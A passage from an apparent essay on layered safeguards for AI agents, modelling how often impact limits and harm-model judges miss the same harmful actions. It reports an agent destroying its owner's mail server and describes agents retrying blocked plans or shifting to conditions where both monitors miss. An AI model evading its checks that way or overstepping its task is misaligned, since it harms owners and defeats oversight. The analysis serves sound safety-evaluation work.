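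*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a real agent that overlooked something just as basic. To keep a secret for somebody other than its owner, the agent could have asked that person to change a password. Instead it destroyed its own mail server, apparently without realising that its owner would lose the use of it too. *Agents of Chaos* compares this with the frame problem in early AI, where programmers had to write explicit rules for what each action would change and what it would leave unchanged.

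The agent probably had some grasp of the concept, since a modern language model can explain that a mail server's owner uses it for mail. But it seems not to have used that knowledge when it chose the action, much as the coding agent treated Windows junctions as ordinary folders during its clean-up. So if the shop's harm model can define "the only copy" when asked, that is poor evidence that the concept affects its scores.

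### Too much detail

A world model can also make too many distinctions. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the observation that, physically, everything an AI system does has an impact. Even switching it on leaves particles in different places. Their remedy was to describe the world with millions or billions of chosen variables and treat two worlds as equivalent if all the variables have the same values. One version of the penalty is

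R = the largest value of |P(V if the AI is on) − P(V if it is off)|

where V is any possible set of values for the variables. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The variables don't need precise definitions, because the protection comes from having so many that an AI system couldn't take over the world without disturbing some of them.

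This seems a promising way to keep a limit's concepts separate from a harm model's, since nobody chose the air pressure in Dhaka for its connection with harm. On the shop's server, the equivalent might be the contents of 10,000 small blocks spread evenly across the disk. Wiping the disk would change a large share of them. Deleting the two-gigabyte archive would affect only about 50, and so would deleting two gigabytes of temporary files. The limit could detect a disk wipe, but it couldn't distinguish deleting an archive that has no other copy from deleting temporary files.

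Now suppose the agent adds 90,000 more details, such as timestamps, memory contents and the timing of network traffic, and the limit measures the share of details that change. Any command, even a harmless restart, changes between 29,000 and 31,000 of the 100,000 details. Deleting the archive changes about 50 more, far too few to stand out from that variation. Of 100 commands the agent proposes, 90 are harmless and 10 destroy the only copy of some data. The harm model misses four of those 10.

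| Impact cap | Harmless commands that pass the impact limit | Destructive commands that pass the impact limit | Joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0 |
| 0.35 | 90 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 4 |

With the lower cap there are no joint misses, but the agent does no work. The agent can work under the higher cap, but the impact limit then stops nothing, so every miss by the harm model becomes a joint miss. A cap of 0.30 would block about half the harmless commands and only slightly more than half the destructive ones. A joint miss rate of zero at the lower cap therefore does not show whether the layers could fail independently at a usable setting.

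Armstrong and Levinstein anticipated this difficulty, warning that in some cases no weight on their penalty might be both safe and useful.

The shop could give the order archive a large weight and ignore network timings. Lindner and colleagues similarly argued that impact measures need some notion of which changes are good, neutral or bad, since people care much more about a hurricane than about an ordinary change in the weather. Somebody has to supply that information, and its source affects how independent the layers are. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested that an AI system could choose a broad set of goals likely to include the ones people have. If a language model chose those goals and also supplied the harm model's labels, anything it failed to think of could be missing from both layers. The person who runs the shop's backups could instead list the irreplaceable data. That would also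 bring values into the limit, but the person's oversights would probably differ from the language model's.

### When the agent changes its ontology

Giving the agent a better world model doesn't automatically improve the layers that judge its actions. De Blanc used the term *ontological crisis* for what happens when an agent replaces its ontology and its old goal no longer has a clear meaning. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it needs some way to translate the goal into the new model's terms. The same can happen to an impact limit or harm model whose scores refer to the old ontology.

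De Blanc tested a translation method on a simple example. An agent whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor believes the corridor has four positions, then discovers it has five. The method looks for translations in both directions between the old and new models, so that each reproduces the other's predictions as closely as possible. In the best of 10 runs, the ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, so the goal kept its meaning. The new middle position matched each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half.

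That worked well for a goal at the end of the corridor. But suppose the third old position had a harm score of 1 and the others had 0. The new middle position would get a score of about 0.5, whether or not it was dangerous. If both layers used this translation, they would both rely on the same guessed score. De Blanc described the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and is impractical for large ones.

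For the server agent, a translated score has the form

new score of x = old score of the translation of x

Suppose an upgrade lets the agent distinguish an only copy from a file with duplicates. Both layers still use the old ontology, which has just one category, "file", so each layer gives the two kinds of file the same score. The agent can now identify the archive as irreplaceable, but both layers still treat it as an ordinary file. To fix this, the shop has to redefine or retrain at least one layer to use the new distinction.

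### Questions that reveal a shared gap

The shop can look for missing concepts by asking these questions about each entry on its list of large harmful actions:

1. **Which fact makes this action harmful when a similar one would be routine?** For the archive, it is that no other copy exists. For the mail server, it is that the owner uses it too.
2. **Would any input to each layer be different if that fact were different?** If both layers receive identical inputs for an only copy and a duplicate, neither can distinguish them, however well it was trained.
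3. **Did the training data record the fact?** People who label actions from a log can't take account of something the log leaves out. Two models trained on different logs may still have the same gap if the logs use the same fields.
4. **Who chose the limit's features, weights and auxiliary goals, and who labelled the harm model's examples?** The same person or language model could have forgotten the same thing twice.
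5. **How does each layer treat something that fits none of its categories?** If both treat an unfamiliar object as an ordinary file, both may pass its deletion.
6. **Has the agent's world model changed since the shop last set up the two layers?** If so, staff should check whether the layers use the new distinctions or translate them back into the old ones.
7. **How much harmless work does the impact limit block?** If it blocks nearly everything, the shop should repeat the first six questions with the cap it would need for the agent to do its job.

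## Estimating how often both layers will miss

After listing the causes that its two layers share, the online shop still has to estimate how often those causes will make both layers miss. Reliability engineers have several models for this, and each requires some information beyond the layers' separate miss rates.

If two layers each miss 1% of the large harmful actions that both should stop, their joint miss rate would be 0.01% if their failures were independent. But the separate rates alone allow any joint rate from 0 to 1%. These limits are the Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that such bounds are often too wide to be useful for systems of several AI agents.

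### The beta-factor model

The simplest way to narrow the range is to divide each layer's misses into two groups. A fraction β of them has a shared cause that always defeats both layers, and the rest have unrelated causes. If each layer misses a fraction p of harmful actions, then approximately

P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, shared causes make both layers miss in 0.1% of cases. Unrelated misses coincide in another 0.9% × 0.9% ≈ 0.008%. The total is about 0.108%, roughly eleven times the 0.01% expected if the layers failed independently, even though only a tenth of each layer's misses come from shared causes.

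*The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) cites hardware data in which beta ranges from 0.07 to 0.4. If two layers each miss 1%, their joint miss rate would be 0.08% at the low end of that range and 0.40% at the high end. The paper also repeats an example of a system that needs at least two of its three components to work. The system's failure probability stays below 1 in 1,000 if each component fails no more than 1.8% of the time and failures are independent. With a realistic beta, that limit falls to about 0.5%.

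Littlewood doubted that beta stays the same as components improve, since common faults may be harder to remove than other faults. Suppose the shop retrains both layers and cuts the misses with unrelated causes from 0.9% to 0.1%, without reducing the misses with shared causes. Each layer's miss rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, but the joint rate falls only from 0.108% to 0.100%, because beta has risen from 10% to 50%. If the shop still used a beta of 10%, it would calculate a joint rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the actual rate.

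### Where engineers get beta

Nuclear engineers estimate these quantities from records of real failures. Staff at Idaho National Laboratory search event and equipment reports from US nuclear plants for failures that contributed to common-cause events, then code them into a database for the NRC. Suppose the records for pairs of backup pumps contain 90 failures of one pump alone and five events in which a shared cause disabled both pumps. That makes 100 pump failures, 10 of them from shared causes, so beta is 10%.

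Many analysts use a related method, the alpha-factor model. O'Connor and Mosleh, in *Extending the Alpha Factor Model for Cause Based Treatment*, describe it as using an empirical ratio between independent and common-cause failures. Analysts also have to decide which components are similar enough to share causes. Uncertainty in modelling common causes can lead analysts to overestimate the danger, according to a report by the NRC and Idaho National Laboratory.

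Other industries often estimate beta from a system's design. IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for electronic control systems, includes tables for estimating beta (IEC, 2000). The checklist in *BETAPLUS CCF Model, Scoring Criteria* includes questions about whether signal cables run separately, whether the channels use different technologies, and whether separate people developed them from separate requirements without communicating. A scoring method converts the answers into a beta.

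Neither approach gives the shop a number it can trust. Nobody has a comparable record of impact limits and learned harm models failing together, and several things make one hard to build:

- Researchers have tested most impact limits in games and grid worlds, so there are few failures from ordinary use.
- Two pairs of layers may have less in common than two pumps of the same type, and a new version of the harm model may fail on different actions from the old one.
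- A joint miss enters the record only if somebody notices the damage and traces it back to both layers.

Nobody has the failure data needed to turn answers to a checklist for AI layers into a reliable beta, though the checklist itself would be easy to write. IEC (2010) describes the existing method as covering hardware-related common-cause failures, so it can't provide a beta for AI layers. The shop could still calculate its joint miss rate with betas of 7% and 40% to see how much its decision depends on beta, as long as it treats neither value as an estimate for its own layers.

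### Situations that are hard for both layers

Two layers can also fail together without a shared fault, because some situations are hard for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, analysed this for programs that different people write to the same specification. In their model, θ(x) is the share of all the programs people might write that would fail on input x.

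If someone picks two programs at random and runs both on the same input, the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over inputs gives

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is how often both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance measures how much difficulty differs between inputs. It can't be negative, so random pairs of programs fail together at least that often on average, and exactly that often only if every input is equally hard.

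Eckhardt and Lee illustrated this with two similar coins. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. The conditions are equally likely, so each coin lands tails half the time overall. Both land tails in 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 26% of tosses, whereas independence would give 25%. The coins don't affect each other, but a tail on one is evidence for the 60% condition, under which the other is also more likely to land tails.

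The difference is small for coins because the two conditions are similar, but it could be very large for the shop's layers. Suppose that 99% of harmful actions occur in familiar situations and 1% occur under distribution shift, for example after the shop moves to a new kind of storage. Suppose also that the layers are conditionally independent, meaning that within each type of situation, a miss by one layer doesn't change the probability that the other misses.

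| | Familiar situations | Distribution shift | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions | 99% | 1% | 100% |
| Missed by the impact limit | 0.2% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Missed by the harm model | 0.2% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Missed by both | 0.0004% | 64% | 0.64% |

The joint rate for all cases is

0.99 × 0.002² + 0.01 × 0.8² ≈ 0.0064

Both layers miss in 0.64% of cases, about 64 times the rate if they failed independently. Nearly all of these joint misses occur in the 1% of cases under distribution shift. When one layer misses, the probability that the case is under distribution shift rises from 1% to 80%, so the probability that the other layer also misses rises from 1% to 64%.

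A test that contained only familiar situations would greatly underestimate how often both layers miss. The shop would find a miss rate of 0.2% for each layer and calculate a joint rate of 4 in a million, while the real rate was 1,600 times higher. Eliminating every miss in familiar situations would still leave a joint rate of 0.64%. Halving one layer's miss rate under distribution shift, from 80% to 40%, would halve the joint rate, and doing the same for both layers would reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

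Conditional independence is also an optimistic assumption. If both layers use the same mistaken world model, they may miss the same 80% of shifted cases, which would raise the joint miss rate to at least 0.8%. But most of the increase over the independent figure would occur even if the layers shared no components.

Even accurate components can fail together more often than independence predicts, because the variance in difficulty across inputs can be large compared with a low average failure rate. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, programs fail on an average of 2 inputs in 10,000, and several programs vote on each answer. Five programs would bring the system's failure probability below one in a billion if they failed independently, but it would take 17 with a plausible spread of difficulty.

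### When different methods help

Eckhardt and Lee's formula treats the two programs as random picks from the same population. An impact limit and a harm model are different kinds of system, so a situation that is hard for one may be easy for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the analysis to programs that developers build with different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A and θ_B, and

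P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail in the same situations, and negative if one tends to succeed where the other fails. A negative covariance makes the joint failure rate lower than it would be if the methods failed independently.

Suppose the shop encounters two kinds of distribution shift, each affecting 1% of harmful actions. The first is new storage software that makes the impact limit's forecasts fail, but the harm model still flags the commands as destructive. The second is a new kind of record that is missing from the harm model's training data, but the impact limit still detects that deleting the records would close off many options.

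| | Familiar situations | New storage | New records | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful actions | 98% | 1% | 1% | 100% |
| Missed by the impact limit | 0.2% | 80% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| Missed by the harm model | 0.2% | 0.2% | 80% | 1.0% |
| Missed by both | 0.0004% | 0.16% | 0.16% | 0.0036% |

Each layer's overall miss rate is unchanged, but the joint rate is now about a third of what it would be if the layers failed independently, and nearly 180 times lower than 0.64%.

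An impact limit and a harm model could plausibly complement each other in this way if the harm model judges commands from their text and the impact limit calculates lost options from a separate forecast. The advantage would shrink if the harm model scored the impact limit's forecast, because both layers would then fail on new storage. It would also shrink if both layers lacked a concept needed to interpret the new records.

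The layers' complementary strengths must also appear in the hard cases to lower the joint miss rate noticeably. Suppose the layers had opposite weaknesses in familiar situations and never missed the same action there, but each missed 80% under one shared kind of shift. The joint rate would remain 0.64%, because familiar situations had contributed only about 4 joint misses in a million.

In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) thought that nobody could yet justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. They noted that researchers had calculated a negative value from one set of experimental data, but the experiment was contrived and included 42 programs, far more than any real project would produce. They still found some support for using different methods even if the covariance is positive. For equally reliable programs, Eckhardt and Lee's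 result is the worst case within the wider model, and real differences between methods should improve on it.

Littlewood and colleagues added that a greater difference between methods doesn't always make a better pair. The second method may fail in different places but be so much less accurate that two programs built with the first would do better. For the shop, this counts against installing a weak impact limit only because it looks unlike the harm model.

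Both formulas also average over all the programs a method might produce, but the shop has one impact limit and one harm model. Littlewood and colleagues showed that a similar formula holds for a specific pair of programs if each θ is replaced by 1 for inputs on which the corresponding program fails and 0 for all others. The covariance then describes the shop's two layers, but calculating it directly requires knowing which actions each layer misses.

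### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of whether separately written programs fail independently came from research on *N-version programming*, in which several programs perform the same task and vote on the answer. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with the method again now that language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

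*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment with 27 programs written by students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked separately from one specification for a simplified anti-missile system. Each program read simulated radar data and produced 241 intermediate and final results, including whether to launch an interceptor. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random test cases. Each program was given a different set so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them.

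Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully tested reference program. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the reference. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs.

At least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 126 such inputs. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, far too large to be chance. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. All the common faults in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so bad habits shared by students at one university don't explain them.

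The dependence varied greatly from pair to pair. The last column below shows how many joint failures there would be if the two programs failed independently, calculated by multiplying their failure rates.

| Pair of programs | Failures of each program | Joint failures | Joint failures if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 325 | 2 |
| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 71 | 0.03 |
| 3 and 22 | 2,297 and 9,656 | 52 | 22 |
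| 7 and 22 | 71 and 9,656 | 0 | 0.7 |

Program 12 failed every time program 7 did, so pairing them would have given no protection against program 7's errors. Pairing program 7 with program 22 would have caught all of those errors, even though program 22 was the least reliable of the 27 programs. The average rate of shared failures across all pairs would have been a poor estimate for either pair.

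Roughly half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not at a computer's limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by measuring an angle, but forgot that the angle could be either 0 or 180 degrees. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed on every input where the second did. But Knight and Leveson later explained that many coincident failures came from apparently unrelated faults that affected the same inputs.

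Voting still helped. Systems of three programs failed about 4 times in 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for single programs. But Littlewood and colleagues pointed out that some of these systems were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several former students criticized the experiment, arguing that the problem was small, the testing inadequate and the programming too casual to count as proper N-version programming. Avizienis suggested that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with programs in six languages, in which identical faults were rare.

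Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs were at least as reliable as those in the critics' experiments for which failure rates were available. Programs had to pass the 200 test cases to enter the experiment, in addition to the students' own testing. Knight and Leveson considered both projects small by industrial standards, since their programs averaged 554 lines and UCLA's Pascal program had 1,288. They said UCLA's specification was much longer because it prescribed much of the design, which left the programmers less freedom to differ.

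Knight and Leveson's most important answer was that the UCLA experiment's published results counted identical faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. They could find no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. They also cited a NASA-led experiment, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, which used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. Its researchers, who included one of the critics, also rejected independence.

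Knight and Leveson had much the stronger case on whether the programs failed independently. They limited their conclusion to the one problem they studied and said they didn't know whether it would extend to others. They concluded that people should not rely on reliability figures that assumed independence, not that N-version programming was useless. The critics were right that short programs written by students are a limited guide to industrial software, but nobody had shown that professionals would make fewer mistakes in common.

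The UCLA figures are also relevant to Littlewood's doubt about a constant beta. The researchers found one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs, and another among the 11 they found afterwards. These counts are very small, but they fit the idea that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

The shop can't apply this experiment's tenfold excess of joint failures to its own layers, which do different jobs and so may have less in common than 27 solutions to the same problem. But the students worked separately, many of them thousands of kilometres apart, and their programs still failed together. So buying the impact limit and harm model from different suppliers isn't enough to establish independence. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments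 can't establish independence either when failure rates are extremely low.

### An agent that tries many plans

All the rates so far are for a single harmful action. An agent that proposes many of them has many chances to get one past both layers. If each plan has a probability q of passing, and errors on different plans are independent, then after n plans

P(at least one passes) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

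| Harmful plans tried | Joint miss rate 0.01% | Joint miss rate 0.108% | Joint miss rate 0.64% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.64% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 6.2% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 10% | 47% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 66% | 99.8% |
| 10,000 | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000, an agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans has a 63% chance of finding one that passes. An agent can do this without intending harm, because some guardrails, such as SafePred, tell a blocked agent to revise its plan and try again. If the server agent wrongly believes that the order database is a test copy, each revision may be another way of deleting the live data, and the agent will keep revising until a plan passes or it gives up.

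The calculation assumes independence across plans, meaning that the verdict on one plan doesn't help predict the verdict on the next. This assumption is separate from independence between the layers, and it will often be false. If all 10,000 plans are rewordings of the same deletion and the layers treat every rewording alike, the agent has effectively tried one plan, with a 0.01% chance of success. If the plans are 100 different ideas with 100 rewordings each, the chance is about 1%.

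Evidence from Knight and Leveson's programs suggests that results can fall almost anywhere between these extremes. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ammann and Knight slightly changed inputs on which the programs had failed. Depending on the fault, the program failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. Rewording a plan might therefore make no difference to one kind of miss and remove another entirely.

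Differences between installations also matter. Suppose the layers never miss together at 99 shops out of 100, but both miss the same 1% of harmful plans at the remaining one. The average joint rate is still 1 in 10,000. An agent that tries 10,000 harmful plans will almost certainly get one through at the weak shop and none at the others, so its chance of success at a randomly chosen shop is about 1%, compared with 63% if every shop had the average rate. But if one harmful plan has already passed, the shop must be the weak one, and the next plan has a 1% chance of passing, a hundred times the average. Littlewood derived the same effect for hardware, where a component that has failed once is more likely to be a weak one, and so more likely to fail again.

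If the agent chooses plans without learning from the results, links of this kind make it less likely to succeed at least once than the formula gives for the same average miss rate. An agent that learns which plans get through can have a much higher chance of success than the formula gives. In the distribution-shift example, the joint miss rate averaged 0.64% but was 64% in shifted situations. An agent that discovered this could move its work to the new storage before trying anything harmful. Even if errors on different plans were independent there, it would have an 87% chance of success within two plans and 95% within three.

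Such an agent has changed how often each situation occurs, so the shop's original joint miss rate no longer applies. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured how checks on AI agents' actions fail together. Yang similarly warns that near-independence in a test without an adaptive attacker offers no assurance against an attack aimed at the joint misses.

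## Testing both layers on the same actions

The online shop can measure joint misses directly by giving both layers the same harmful actions and counting those that both allow. Its ordinary logs are a poor substitute, because once one layer blocks an action, the other may never score it.

### Running the test

1. Collect examples from the shop's list of large harmful actions that both layers should stop. Keep the agent's notes and recent command output with each action, because a layer that reads them may repeat their mistakes.
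2. For each shared item on the dependency map, add cases in which that item is wrong, such as a live database with a test label.
3. Fix both caps before the test, at values that let the agent do its ordinary work.
4. Score every action with both layers on a copy of the servers, and record both verdicts even if one layer has already blocked the action.
5. Multiply the two miss rates and compare the result with the share of actions that both layers missed.
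6. Repeat the comparison for easy and hard actions separately, and again under deliberate distribution shift.
7. Run both layers on harmless actions and count how many of them at least one layer blocks.

The false alarm count shows how many harmless actions the agent loses in exchange for protection. Suppose each layer wrongly blocks 5% of harmless actions, and either layer can stop an action alone. If these errors are independent, the agent loses 9.75% of its harmless actions. If both layers block the same ones, it loses only 5%. Overlap in false alarms is therefore useful, even though overlap in misses is dangerous.

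### Separating difficulty from shared causes

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 harmful actions. The impact limit misses 100, the harm model misses 80, and both miss the same 40. If the layers failed independently, both would miss only 8 (1,000 × 0.10 × 0.08).

Some of the excess may come from actions that are hard for any layer, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. To check this, the shop sorts the actions by difficulty and multiplies the miss rates within each group.

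| Actions | Missed by the impact limit | Missed by the harm model | Joint misses expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 together | 100 | 80 | 8 |
| 800 easy | 20 | 16 | 0.4 |
| 200 hard | 80 | 64 | 25.6 |
| Easy and hard, added up | 100 | 80 | 26 |

Conditional independence predicts 26 joint misses, so difficulty explains 18 of the 32 above the original prediction. Chance would typically change the count by only about three, so the other 14 are too many to attribute to it.

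They could still come from differences in difficulty that the split was too coarse to capture. Suppose 100 of the hard actions were very hard, and the impact limit missed 70 of these and the harm model 56. On the other 100 hard actions, the impact limit missed 10 and the harm model 8. The predicted number of joint misses would then be 39.2 + 0.8 + 0.4, or about 40, leaving none unexplained.

The difficulty ratings mustn't come from the two layers' own verdicts, because that would automatically put every joint miss in the hard group. The shop could ask staff to rate the actions beforehand or base the ratings on other models' errors. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that in pairs of safeguards without a guard model, difficulty accounted for 71% of the association between failures.

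Whatever the explanation, 4% of the harmful actions still get past both layers. The split helps the shop decide what to fix. Staff can also review each of the 40 joint misses for a cause that appears on the dependency map.

### Testing under deliberate distribution shift

*Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of shift for agents that use tools. For the server agent, they might look like this:

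- **Requests:** staff use unfamiliar wording or ask for a new kind of job.
- **Tools:** the backup program's delete command gets a new name or new options.
- **Observations:** a command that normally lists files returns an error or nothing at all.
- **Whole domain:** the agent moves from the shop's servers to its payment system, so that requests, tools and observations all change together.

A shift can also grow as the agent works. An unexpected error message may give the agent a false belief, which then affects every later action it proposes. The test should therefore include whole tasks as well as single commands.

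The caps have to stay where they were before the shift. *Trust No Tool* (2026) describes a test of this kind. The researchers used 200 familiar cases to set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. With the thresholds unchanged, they then tested the detectors on 1,040 harmful cases involving 17 unfamiliar families of tools. Their own detector caught 99.5% of these, while a simple statistical classifier caught 18.5%. The unfamiliar cases were all harmful, so the test could not show whether false alarms rose.

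A new test set may not differ much from the training data. In *DRAFT* (2026), a safety judge with ordinary fine-tuning did well on a second benchmark whose tasks and risks closely resembled its training data. When the training and test benchmarks had different tools and attacks, a judge trained the same way gave almost everything the same verdict. If that verdict were always "unsafe", the judge would have a miss rate of zero, and only harmless test actions would reveal the problem.

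Many harm models already face inputs very different from their training data when a company installs them. According to *AgentDoG* (2026), most existing guard models learned from single prompts or short conversations. On long records of agents using tools, some of them detected very few unsafe cases, and ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 10%.

### Rules and language models on 1,119 actions

In October 2026, Yang published what seems to be the closest measurement to the one the shop needs. It covers five gates, checks an action must pass before it runs. One was a set of 174 hand-written rules from AgentTrust, a safety tool Yang also developed. Each rule looks for a pattern in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models from the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus lines. Every gate could return "allow", "warn", "block" or "review", where "review"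 passes the decision to a person.

The 1,119 actions came from three test sets:

- 300 actions that the AgentTrust team had used to tune the rules.
- 630 actions that the team wrote after releasing a version of the rules. When an action exposed a gap, they added a rule for it and kept the action in the set.
- 189 actions in areas that the rules did not target, such as cloud identity and software supply chains.

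Of these, 560 were actions that a gate should block. For those 560, the table counts any answer other than "block" as a miss. On that strict count, the rules missed 13.9%, GPT-5.5 9.8%, Haiku 13.6%, Opus 10.9% and Sonnet 19.1%.

| Pair of gates | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Equivalent independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and GPT-5.5 | 8 | 10 | 1.88 |
| Rules and Haiku | 11 | 14 | 1.86 |
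| Rules and Opus | 8 | 7 | 2.09 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 15 | 14 | 2.03 |
| GPT-5.5 and Haiku | 7 | 31 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Opus | 6 | 27 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5 and Sonnet | 11 | 32 | 1.44 |
| Haiku and Opus | 8 | 35 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 15 | 52 | 1.30 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 12 | 53 | 1.22 |

The rules and a judge missed about as many actions together as independence predicts, while two judges missed roughly three to five times as many. The last column converts each result into the number of independent layers that would give the same protection:

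equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(first miss rate × second miss rate))

Two independent layers score 2, while two that always fail together score 1 if their miss rates are equal and slightly more if they aren't. In the shop's worked example, the separate miss rates are 10% and 8% and the joint rate is 4%, which gives a score of 1.33. The shop's two layers would therefore overlap about as much as two of Yang's language-model judges.

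Using judges from different companies made little difference. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 did slightly better than pairs of Claude models, but the GPT-5.5 verdicts came from an older collection with no record of the exact model version or settings. Yang then added a DeepSeek judge with full records and tested it on 431 of the actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave scores between 1.26 and 1.34, about the same as a pair of Claude models, and pairing it with the rules gave 1.83.

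The results also depended heavily on whether "review" counted as a stop. GPT-5.5 answered "review" on 47 of the 560 actions. Counting those answers as stops lowers its miss rate from 9.8% to 1.4% and changes it from an ordinary judge to by far the best one. This choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. The shop should count "review" as a stop only if somebody will examine the action before it runs.

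A gate's own miss rate was a poor guide to how many joint misses it prevented. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules' miss rate fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the extra rules caught only actions that every group of three judges already caught. If the shop improves its impact limit, it should check whether joint misses fall too.

### Why the results stop short of independence

Yang wanted to show that the rules and judges were independent, which requires more than failing to find a link between them. The test used the odds ratio, which compares a judge's odds of missing an action the rules missed with its odds of missing one they caught. A ratio of 1 means independence, and Yang decided in advance to accept anything reliably between 0.5 and 2. None of the four pairs passed. Three had too few joint misses to pass even if the ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test,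 but so did a pair of judges that clearly failed together, so Yang rejected that test as useless.

The estimated share of the judges' overlap that came from difficulty also varied, from 32% to 62%, depending on which other gates Yang used to rate difficulty and how "review" was counted.

The rules did well partly because they were tested on familiar actions. They missed about 6% of the actions they should have blocked in each of the first two test sets, but 53% in the set they did not target. Even a fully independent layer that misses half of the harmful actions can only halve the other layer's misses. Yang also tested 558 risky commands collected by another team, and every gate missed most of them. On these commands, the overlap between the rules' misses and a judge's was about halfway between the level expected from independence and complete overlap.

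Error rates also changed with the testing conditions. When Yang repeated the test with what the records listed as the same version of Opus, it missed 72 harmful actions instead of 48. The same version of Sonnet blocked 76 of 379 harmless actions instead of 6. The contrast between rule pairs and judge pairs appeared in both collections, so it is better established than any single rate. In the main collection, the service answered 50 of 112 batches with an older Opus than Yang had requested, usually without warning, so the shop should record which model produced each verdict.

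### How a hand-written rule differs from an impact limit

A hand-written rule compares a command's text with patterns that somebody considered dangerous. It uses no world model, so a false belief about what the command will do can't change whether the rule blocks it. For instance, a rule against deleting storage volumes would have blocked the PocketOS deletion.

An impact limit scores the change that a command is predicted to cause, so it can detect damage from commands that the rule writers didn't anticipate, but only if the prediction is right.

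Yang's results for the rules are therefore most relevant to limits enforced outside the agent, such as quotas and permissions. If the impact limit gets its predictions from a language model, the overlap between two judges may be a better guide. The shop's main concern is that the gates could adopt a false belief from the agent. Neither comparison tests this, because the judges read only the proposed action, not the agent's notes or forecasts.

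### Errors that language models share

A shop that uses a different language model for each layer might expect the two models to make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on more than 350 models. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

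| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement expected from random wrong answers | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these similarities. So replacing both of the shop's models with better ones could reduce each layer's misses but increase the share of misses that the layers have in common.

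Part of this agreement may come from the questions. Kim and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't account for some questions being harder or some wrong answers being closer to correct. The measure also can't be applied directly to the layers' verdicts. The only way to miss a harmful action is to allow it, so two layers that both miss one will always agree. The finding is more relevant to forecasts, because two language models that wrongly predict what a command will do may well predict the same wrong result.

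Studies of language models as judges also find shared errors on other tasks. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and that changing the model family, prompt or training seed did not remove the shared errors. Mixing model families can still reduce them. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families.

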